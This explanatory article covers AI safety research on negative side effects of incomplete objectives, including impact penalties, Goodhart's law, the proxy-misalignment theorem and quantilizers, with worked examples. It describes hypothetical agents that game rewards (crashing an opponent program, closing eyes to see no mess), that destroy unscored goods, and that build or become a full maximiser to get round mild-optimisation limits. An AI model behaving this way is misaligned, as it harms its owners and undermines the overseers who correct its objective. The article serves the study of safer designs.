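# Side effects of incomplete objectives: quantilizers and low-impact AI

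## What an objective leaves out, and two ways to respond

An AI system that pursues an objective can damage things the objective does not mention. AI safety researchers call this a negative side effect. In their usual example, which appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going straight through is the most effective way to move the box.

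The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could do many other kinds of harm in the same room. Amodei and colleagues mention a shorted electrical socket and damaged walls, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Finding and penalising every such harm may not be feasible. Two families of proposals therefore try to contain the damage without a full list. Mild optimisation limits how hard the system searches for a high score. Low-impact AI discourages the system from changing the world more than its task requires.

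### Objectives, policies and side effects

Most research on the problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, improves by trial and error against a numerical score. At each step the world is in some state s, which covers everything relevant at that moment, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. The agent's objective, the rule that scores what it does or brings about, is a reward function R(s) that gives each state a number. The agent's score is the sum of these numbers over time. A policy, written π, is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score, which is the average over all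 possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

True utility is how good an outcome is by everything people care about, including whatever the objective omits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses r* for the designer's real preferences over outcomes and r̂ for the approximation that the agent receives. If ρ(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under policy π, the agent picks the policy that maximizes the sum of ρ(o | π) · r̂(o) over all outcomes. That policy's expected true utility is the same sum with r* in place of r̂.

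An example with invented numbers shows how much the objective's score can differ from the true utility. Suppose delivering the box earns 100 points and each step subtracts one. The route through the vase takes ten steps and the route around it takes twelve, so they score 90 and 88, and a maximiser goes through the vase. If the owner values the vase at 50 points, the true utilities are 40 and 88, so the agent gives up 48 points of true utility to raise its score by two. It would do the same if the vase were worth a million points, because its objective doesn't include the vase's value. This is why Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

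A side effect is a change that the task did not require and the objective does not score. It is negative if people mind it. Some negative side effects are unavoidable. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but may have to run over ants if it works outdoors. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that users may accept such a system as it is once they learn that the effect is unavoidable.

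### Why designers leave things out

Classical AI faced a closely related difficulty, known as the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, used formal logic to reason about actions and found it hard to state what an action does without also stating everything it does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: after someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it has the new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that a blue object is now in the garden, but the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving it changed its colour.

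The obvious fix is to add a "frame axiom" for each non-effect, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, so a modest domain of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs nearly 100,000. Logicians eventually found workable ways to replace these axioms with the "common sense law of inertia", the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

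That solution does not carry over to objectives. The law of inertia is a default assumption for making predictions. It helps a robot work out that crossing the room will not repaint the walls, and a robot that predicts well will also foresee that the direct route breaks the vase. But predicting the breakage does not make it count against the route. By default, a reward function assigns zero value to anything the designer did not include.

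In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue persuasively that designers write down so little because people forget to state many of the preferences that the world around them already satisfies. For example, a householder, Alice, asks a robot to go to the purple door. She does not think to mention the vases, since they are already unbroken, partly because she has been walking around them.

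Shah and colleagues turned this observation into a method. Their algorithm uses the state of a room when the robot arrives to infer which reward function would have led Alice to leave the room like that. In a simulated room, it inferred a negative reward for broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase without being told to. The method seems useful, but it can still miss preferences. In another room, the vase was far from any sensible route of Alice's but directly on the robot's. The robot broke it, because the intact vase gave no information about what Alice wanted. This happened when the algorithm was given Alice's starting point; with a uniform distribution over possible starting points, it did take into account paths that break vases. The method also assumes that the robot has a model of how its environment works and hand-written features to describe it, which the researchers call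 unrealistic.

Marklund and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument. They measure how many bits of information about people's real preferences a designer must supply to produce a given objective. Under the conditions they assume, a fixed objective that scores outcomes is safe for a sufficiently capable agent only if that number is prohibitively large.

### The task part and the environment part

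Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the omission a place in the formula. They split the reward that the designer ought to have written into two components:

R(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s)

R_task covers the job, such as getting the box across the room. R_env covers how the agent should behave in its surroundings, whatever the job is. Designers build an agent for a specific purpose, so they can fairly easily anticipate what belongs in R_task. Errors tend to occur in R_env because it has to deal with everything else that could happen. In the vase example, the designer wrote a reasonable R_task and left R_env at zero.

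If the world is already arranged largely to suit people, most of R_env amounts to a list of things to leave alone. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty on large changes can roughly approximate it. This approximation ignores whether a change is good or bad and depends on the present state of the world being worth preserving.

They also propose a test for whether the objective causes a side effect. A side effect comes from the reward if it would still occur under the optimal policy, which a hypothetical oracle could find for any reward function. By this test, the broken vase comes from the reward, since an agent more skilled at the task would only be more certain to take the direct route that breaks it.

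Researchers treat accidents during learning as a separate problem, called safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A robot that already had the best cleaning policy would have no reason to try this, so the accident comes from how the robot learns.

Reward hacking is harder to separate from side effects. The agent exploits a flaw in the score itself, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. The oracle's policy would do that too, so the test cannot distinguish it from a side effect. The difference is whether the task gets done. The robot has cleaned nothing, whereas the box does reach the other side of the room. Usage varies, however. Lindner and colleagues count the exploitation of bugs in video games as a side effect, while Amodei and colleagues treat reward hacking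 as a separate problem.

Some side effects have little to do with a bad objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. If its objective rewarded only the floor area covered, an optimal policy might well have done the same. If the objective rewarded clean floors and the robot could not recognise what it had hit, the problem was its lack of knowledge, and a better objective would not have helped.

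### Ruthlessness without malice

Writers on AI risk often describe a maximiser as ruthless, which in technical terms means only that it gives no weight to anything its objective does not score. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) that such an agent is ruthless because it lacks any concern for people beyond what helps its score, and that it needs no special malevolence. In one of his examples, a graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce players of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The resulting player requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed, which counted as a win.

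Byrnes argues that the computer runs the reward function as written, and that none of the steps by which these algorithms raise the score refers to the programmer's intention. Byrnes is replying to the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what the programmer meant. The reply seems right for an agent that chooses its actions purely by their effect on a fixed score. Such an agent can know that its owner loves the vase and still have no term in its objective that makes this knowledge matter.

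It is less clear how well the description fits current systems. Byrnes exempts most of today's language models, arguing that they get their abilities mainly by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless. He makes the same case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where a reader objected that reinforcement learning is a growing share of these models' training. If so, the exemption weakens over time. Testers already check whether language-model agents make unrequested changes to the world. ToolEmu, one of the tools listed in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), simulates the agent's tools so that testers can find risky actions without real consequences.

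### Painting one car pink

Designers who cannot write a complete objective can still try to build agents that behave tolerably with an incomplete one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this aim "error tolerance" and contrasts it with "value specification", the effort to get the objective right. The paper lists impact measures and mild optimisation as separate topics, and an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky shows why.

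Suppose someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. In *Mild optimization*, a page on Arbital, the website of explanations that Yudkowsky helped to write, a mildly optimising system paints one car and stops, rather than filling the galaxies with pink cars or working on the twentieth decimal place of its score. Mildness limits how much effort the system puts into the task. A low-impact system instead limits the consequences, painting the car while changing as little else as possible.

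An agent with a modest goal can still behave in extreme ways. Suppose the objective gives 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further cars earn nothing. A maximiser still prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999, and there is always some further precaution, such as painting every car in reach, that would raise the probability slightly. The designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This permits mild plans, but it also permits extreme ones with a 0.99999999 chance. The agent might even replace itself with a maximiser, which would easily meet the threshold. Proposals for mild optimisation therefore have to restrict how the agent selects its plan. The best-known one, the quantilizer, picks at random among the better actions in a trusted set.

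The low-impact approach keeps the search the same but changes its objective, usually by subtracting a penalty for impact from the score. *Low impact*, the companion page on Arbital, explains why this could be easier than listing forbidden effects. Every entry on such a list depends on human values, and the list fails when the agent gains the power to affect something new. "Have fewer side effects" might be a much simpler idea, which a designer could define or an agent could learn with a manageable amount of training, but whether it is simpler remains an open question.

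One reason for doubt is that any count of changes depends on what one counts. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan can look like a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the agent represents it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point about the frame problem. He invented a property, being a "fridgeon", that every particle has whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on or off counts as changing every particle in the universe.

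Each approach can help with a failure of the other. A low-impact agent that is still a maximiser will push its measured impact as close to zero as it can, which is the kind of search that finds flaws in the measure. *Low impact* describes an agent that builds a weather-control system so that its later actions will no longer disturb the weather. An agent that settled for reasonably low impact would put much less optimisation pressure on the same flawed measure.

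Mildness alone has the opposite weakness, because a harmful plan need not be hard to find. Yudkowsky worries about a system that makes little effort itself but builds a second AI to do the job at full strength. In the more ordinary case of the vase, walking in a straight line takes no ingenuity, so an agent that stopped at the first adequate plan would quite likely break the vase. A quantilizer would tend to avoid breaking it if the trusted set consisted of things a careful person might do, but then the protection comes from how careful those actions are. An impact penalty could count the broken vase against the plan even if the agent considered that plan first.

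## What full optimisation does to the goods an objective omits

The broken vase was a single accident on the way to a modest goal, but an agent that keeps improving its score may use up more and more of whatever its objective leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) informally described a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and worked out when it holds. A smaller example than theirs shows the mechanism.

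### Two goods and one budget

Suppose people value two goods, in amounts x and y, and true utility is ln x + ln y. Each extra unit of a good is then worth less than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either good runs out. The goods share a budget, x + y = 10, and the objective counts only x.

| x (the score) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
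| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | about −2.3 |

The world starts with plenty of y and little x, so an agent that raises x does what its owner would have wanted until the two are equal. After that, true utility falls, slowly at first. At (8, 2) the owner is as well off as at the start. The last step in the table adds 0.09 to the score but lowers true utility by 2.3, about five times what the owner gained by moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5). Someone who tested the agent only up to x = 5 would see the score and true utility rise together, and might reasonably conclude that the objective was sound.

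### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L attributes, each of which people value. True utility U and a resource function C both rise with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. In the example, C is x + y − 10. The designer gives the agent a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of them. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually brings the proxy as close as it can to its highest attainable value.

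"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first shows that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to increase a scored one, which would raise the proxy further.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. The main theorem needs two conditions to show that true utility falls below any given level u. First, for every u, the possible states with true utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and it may have to fall further for a lower u. When both conditions hold, every proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility below u, whichever route the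 agent takes. If the first condition fails, some proxy can be optimised in a way that lets true utility keep returning to an acceptable level.

The proof starts from the states worth at least u. Because that set is compact, one of its members has the highest proxy score; call it s\*. From s\*, the agent can give up a little of an omitted attribute and gain a little of a scored one, so a possible state with a higher score exists. That state must be worth less than u, since s\* had the best score of all the states worth u or more. An agent that pushes the proxy to its limit eventually passes the score of s\*, and from then on true utility is below u. In the two-good example with u = 0, s\* lies at about x = 9.899, and any higher score makes true utility negative. (To fit the example to the theorem exactly, one measures each good by its logarithm, which has no floor as y approaches zero.)

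Diminishing returns go a long way towards meeting the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. The set is compact if three things hold:

- every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows;
- utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
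- the resource cost of a further unit never drops below some positive amount.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the designers score only the first two, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair. The loss is limited, however, because lowering an attribute below zero increases its square and leaves no more room for the others. An agent that maximises revenue plus engagement therefore ends with about 7.1 of each and zero of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1 out of a possible 20.

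### When the conditions fail

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In the published reviews, one referee objected that the assumptions that attributes always increase utility and resource use were "doing a lot of work". This seems right, so it is worth checking what happens without these assumptions.

A floor under the omitted good limits the harm. If a law or a physical barrier stops y from falling below 1, the agent ends at (9, 1) with a true utility of 2.20. The owner is then only 0.57 worse off than at the start.

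If the goods do not compete for resources, fully optimising one may do no harm. Suppose y has its own supply and stays at 8 whatever happens to x. Raising x to 10 then brings true utility to ln 80, or 4.38. Such complete separation is probably rare for a capable agent, because almost everything uses time, money, energy and space. Even the vase competed with the task, since sparing it took two extra steps.

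Economists studied this kind of competition among human workers decades ago. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies their results to AI, credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with the basic finding that people shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the economists' distinction between substitutes and complements. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier.

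Complementarity between x and y must be strong to protect y. The theorem requires only that giving up some y always leaves room for a little more x, which can be true even of goods that make each other easier to produce. The condition fails when reducing y also reduces x. For instance, an agent scored on parcels delivered has a reason to keep the vans in repair, but only as far as the repairs increase total deliveries.

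The objective might also set a moderate target for a variable instead of maximising it. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Russell's remark is likely true when maximising a variable takes it to unusual values, but this is less obvious when the variable need only take a plausible value. An agent that wanted x = 6 and no more would stop at (6, 4), where true utility is 3.18, higher than at the start. However, as the post's title suggests, such an agent may still optimise hard to make sure it hits its target, like the agent that wanted a single pink car.

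Naming every good in the objective does not remove the danger either. The philosopher Sven Neth discusses the model in a 2026 preprint, *Against Proxy Optimization*. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds the result insightful but objects that it covers only proxies that leave an attribute out. A proxy might respond to everything people value and still be simpler than their real preferences.

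Cross and colleagues then studied proxies that include every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They looked at the Pareto frontier, the states where raising one attribute means lowering another. If the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives true utility down to a level η or below exactly when some state on the frontier has true utility of η or less. In the two-good example, the objective 99 ln x + ln y includes both goods, but its maximum is at (9.9, 0.1), where true utility is about zero. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

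### Two remedies and what they assume

The simpler of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. If the proxy equals true utility when the omitted attributes are at their starting values, and the agent never changes those values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Impact penalties are meant to approximate this remedy.

The remedy assumes that an agent can leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. It can also rule out useful trades. In the two-good example, the budget is already spent at (2, 8), so holding y at 8 leaves the agent nothing to do. Another NeurIPS referee pointed out that the world changes by itself. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy does not mention its height, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to keep it constant. This is a serious objection to fixing attributes literally,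 and much of the later work on impact is about choosing a better baseline than the starting state.

The other remedy is to update the proxy over time. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and gives the agent a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the agent off. With no further assumptions, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the agent off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in a scored one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from an omitted good only to put the resources into a scored one.

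For such an agent, they prove that a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes raises true utility as long as the world stays close enough to where it was. At (2, 8) the sensitivities are 1/2 for x and 1/8 for y, so the objective should score x. At (5, 5) the sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the agent there. In the model, combining the two remedies by scoring the most and least sensitive attributes and freezing the rest leads to the best possible state.

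The guarantee requires the agent to change the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and not to interfere when they change its objective. People must also know which attributes are most sensitive. The referee who raised the tree objected that computing these sensitivities requires the true utility function, and that a designer who had it could give it to the agent. The objection is strong but perhaps slightly overstated, because an owner at (5, 5) may notice that they no longer want to trade y for x even if they can't write down a formula for how they value both. They would still overlook a good they had never thought about, which is the case the remedy most needs to handle.

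### Knowing when to stop

The rise and fall in the two-good example is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four forms of it, which they expect to appear roughly in this order as optimisation becomes stronger:

- **Regressional:** the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find them less good, on average, than their height suggested.
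- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches unusual states in which the old correlation no longer holds.
- **Adversarial:** other agents manipulate the measure, or a wide enough search turns up strategies that do.

The two-good example is closest to the extremal form. Demski and Garrabrant consider this form especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no warning of it. The score x rises just as steadily after (5, 5) as before, so the score alone could not show when to stop. Not every proxy fails this way. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), as the proxy rises, the goal may fall to its minimum, merely stop being correlated with the proxy, or reach its maximum.

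Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies at varying distances from it, then trained agents on the proxies at different levels of optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that the fall is neither universal nor rare, but because the rewards were random, the figure is weak evidence of how often a real designer's objective would fail.

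Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policies available in a given world then form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function is an arrow pointing toward higher reward. If the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true one is below 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's arrow will at first gain true reward too. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may reduce true reward.

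This gives a rule for early stopping. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the true reward's arrow and the proxy's. Training stops once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Beyond that point, some possible true reward within θ of the proxy would begin to fall.

In the experiments the rule prevented the drop every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because the agent stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall. The rule also depends on θ, since an agent whose true reward lies outside the angle may do as badly as one with no stopping rule. Designers might estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of policies, but the experts would have to notice the omitted goods.

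A sample can also miss the worst case. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, for any test of how closely and how often a proxy agrees with true utility, some proxy passes and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. Their proxy matches true utility almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst point. They concede that training would not naturally produce such a function. Still, the example illustrates why limiting optimisation could help even after careful testing, since a weak search is unlikely to find a very thin spike.

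Marklund and colleagues argued that a safe fixed objective would take a prohibitive amount of information, but they have a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. Their agent starts from a set of policies chosen without any knowledge of its environment or the designer's wishes. It then maximises λ times the proxy score, minus a penalty for moving away from those policies, where λ sets the optimisation pressure. If some of the starting policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some combination of a proxy and a λ above zero lets the agent do better than the starting policies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a useful amount of pressure exists, but a designer would still have to find it without being able to measure true utility.

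## The quantilizer: choosing at random among the better actions

The quantilizer sets the amount of optimisation based on how much harm ordinary behaviour does, which people may be able to estimate. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 and presented it in 2016 at a workshop whose papers appear in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

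### The procedure

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a trusted set of possible actions with a probability for each. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. An "action" can be a single step or a complete plan. The agent then does three things:

1. It ranks the actions by expected score.
2. Starting from the best, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to q, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer has chosen.
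3. It draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If γ(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer takes that action with probability

P(a) = γ(a) / q if a lies inside the top fraction q, and P(a) = 0 if it lies outside.

An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over.

The robot with the box can serve as an example. Delivery earns 100 points and each step costs one, as before. Suppose that people who carry the box choose among four routes with these invented probabilities:

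| Route | Base probability | Score | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 5% | 90 | 10% | 20% |
| Closely around the vase | 30% | 88 | 60% | 80% |
| Move the vase aside, then go straight | 15% | 85 | 30% | 0 |
| Wide detour | 50% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 1, the agent keeps every action and imitates the base distribution. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximiser that always takes the highest-scoring action with a nonzero base probability. In the table, the robot goes through the vase every time if q is 0.05 or less.

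If the owner values the vase at 50 points, the results are:

| Agent | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 83.65 | 2.5 | 81.15 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 87.3 | 5 | 82.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 88.4 | 10 | 78.4 |
| Maximiser | 90 | 50 | 40 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.5 does slightly better than the people it learned from. It avoids their wide detours and breaks the vase only twice as often as they do. At q = 0.25, the harm from extra breakages outweighs the benefit of shorter routes.

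### Why the expected harm stays bounded

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the harm that it does and the objective does not record. Taylor's guarantee requires only that c(a) is never negative. Since the quantilizer divides base probabilities by q, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Multiplying each probability by the cost and adding up gives

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

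So the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. The proof doesn't depend on what the harms are, so the designer doesn't have to list them. In the vase example, the expected harm at q = 0.25 is four times the imitator's, exactly the limit, because all the harm comes from the highest-scoring action.

The difference from a maximiser is much larger when the harmful plan is rare. MIRI describes an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 under the base distribution earns the most money but causes a crash. The crash does 1,000 units of hidden harm, and no other plan does any.

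| Agent | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 1,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to the thin spike in the proxy that Cross and colleagues constructed. If the spike has a base probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects it with probability at most one in 10,000.

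Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on the same information. Suppose the designer knows only that the base distribution has a low expected hidden cost, but not which actions carry it. If an agent makes some action 50 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, all of the hidden cost might lie on that action, and the expected cost would then be 50 times as high. So to guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base cost, wherever the hidden cost lies, an agent must keep each action's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability. Under those caps, the agent gets the highest expected score by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A commenter in the online discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem,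 rather than the general advice to stay close to a safe policy, was the important part of Taylor's work.

The theorem also explains why the agent draws at random. An agent that instead combined the two aims in one formula, for example by maximising the score plus a bonus for resembling what people do, would usually settle on one action. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so the theorem puts no limit on the hidden harm from an agent that picks one of them. A person might have taken any of a million slightly different actions, and the one that the formula selects may be the one with a flaw.

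A quantilizer could also discard the very top of the ranking, since the strangest plans probably score highest. This could help if harmful plans cluster at the top, but if nothing is known about where the harm lies, it lowers the score without improving the guarantee. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* doubts that it would help much in practice, because a lower band of the ranking would, they expect, usually contain bad actions too.

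### Choosing q

The bound implies that if the expected hidden cost under the base distribution is at most k, and the designer can tolerate an expected cost of T, then any q of at least k/T is acceptable. In the stock-market example k is 0.1, so a designer who can accept an expected cost of 5 may use q = 0.02. The same rule applies to the chance of a disaster. If people cause a disaster in one in a million attempts, and the designer accepts one in 10,000, then q can be as low as 0.01.

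A designer can balance the score against the harm by choosing the q that maximises the expected score minus k/q, which is the lowest true utility the quantilizer could have. In the vase example, this is q = 0.5, the best row of the table.

The gains from making q smaller usually shrink quickly. If scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve, the top 10% of actions average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% about 2.7 and the top 0.1% about 3.4. Each step multiplies the possible harm by ten but raises the average score by less than the step before. This seems a good reason to use a moderate q unless the task requires an exceptional plan.

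People know roughly how often movers break vases, but k is hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened. If 1,000 attempts pass without a disaster, we can conclude only that the chance per attempt is probably below about three in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a disaster, and someone must also be able to recognise the harm if it happens.

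### Harms the guarantee does not cover

The proof assumes that actions can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits. Without this assumption, a base distribution can look harmless on average because large harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose half of the ordinary actions do a million units of hidden good and the other half do a million units of hidden harm. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the harmful half.

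Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about these unrecorded effects:

- If the benefits have an upper limit but the harms may be of any size, the quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If the harms have a limit but the benefits do not, either imitation or maximisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.
- If neither has a limit, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

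The second result holds because large benefits among the discarded actions can offset the worst permitted harm in every action the quantilizer keeps. A maximiser faces the same worst case but gets the highest score.

How serious this is depends on the job. When a robot moves boxes, most surprises are probably unpleasant, so Taylor's assumption seems reasonable. The assumption is harder to defend for an agent that acts freely in the world for years, because even trivial choices can have large remote consequences, good and bad, and a very capable system might predict some of them. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games, where the bound can multiply from one decision to the next.

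The proof also assumes that each action has a fixed cost, but some actions are harmless only because they are rare. If one delivery driver in a hundred stops in the bus lane for a minute, the buses lose almost no time, so the measured cost is close to zero. If a company then runs all its vans with a quantilizer at q = 0.05, and stopping in the bus lane is the fastest option, one van in five will stop there and the buses may hardly move. The action becomes 20 times as frequent, which the guarantee allows, but the cost rises by much more than a factor of 20. To apply the guarantee here, the company would have to treat the whole fleet's behaviour as a single action and find a trusted distribution over such actions.

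### Finding a trusted base distribution

The discussion so far assumes a suitable base distribution. Random behaviour is easy to generate but useless for this purpose. A humanoid robot that sends random signals to its motors will nearly always end up twitching on the floor, so only a tiny fraction of its behaviour would carry a box anywhere. The designer would need an extremely small q to get any work done, and the factor 1/q would be too large to offer any protection.

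Human behaviour is a better source, but someone has to fit a model to the record of what people did to get a probability distribution, and the quantilizer inherits the model's mistakes. If people take a harmful action once in 10,000 times and the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000, a limit on the harm calculated from the human rate is ten times too low. Carey notes this problem for agents that learn from a finite set of demonstrations.

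A very accurate model might also leave the quantilizer too little to choose from. Given the exact situation, the model may predict with 99% confidence what a particular person will do. All other actions then have a combined probability of 1%, so at q = 0.1 they fill at most a tenth of the top 10% of the distribution, and the quantilizer takes the predicted action at least 90% of the time. To get more variety, the designer could average the predictions over many people, or over small changes in the situation, such as the order in which a person sees the options. Some of these changes would make the imitated decisions worse, and the designer would have to judge how much variety is safe.

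A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests training a language model, or another imitator of people, that the designer believes is safe and using it as the base distribution. The agent can then draw many samples from it and pick at random among the best, which is related to best-of-n sampling.

In the same discussion, a sceptic asked whether a superintelligent system could fill the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan, so that a random draw would probably select it. The reply was that the powerful system does not write the list but only ranks samples from the trusted model. This answers the objection as long as the designers keep the two jobs separate. The trusted model must then be safe in the situations where the quantilizer will use it.

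### Tasks that no ordinary action achieves

The cap on probabilities limits good actions as well as bad ones. If a person's plan would succeed at some task once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in ten million. To succeed reliably, it needs a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee then only limits harm to a billion times the ordinary amount.

A quantilizer is therefore useful for a hard task only if harmful plans are much rarer than successful ones. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 solves an engineering problem, and one in a million scores just as well by doing something terrible. With q = 0.001, the agent almost always produces a high-scoring plan, and the chance that it is a terrible one is at most one in 1,000. If instead one plan in 1,000 is terrible and one in a million solves the problem, almost all the top-scoring plans are terrible, and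 lowering q toward 0.001 makes the agent more likely to choose one.

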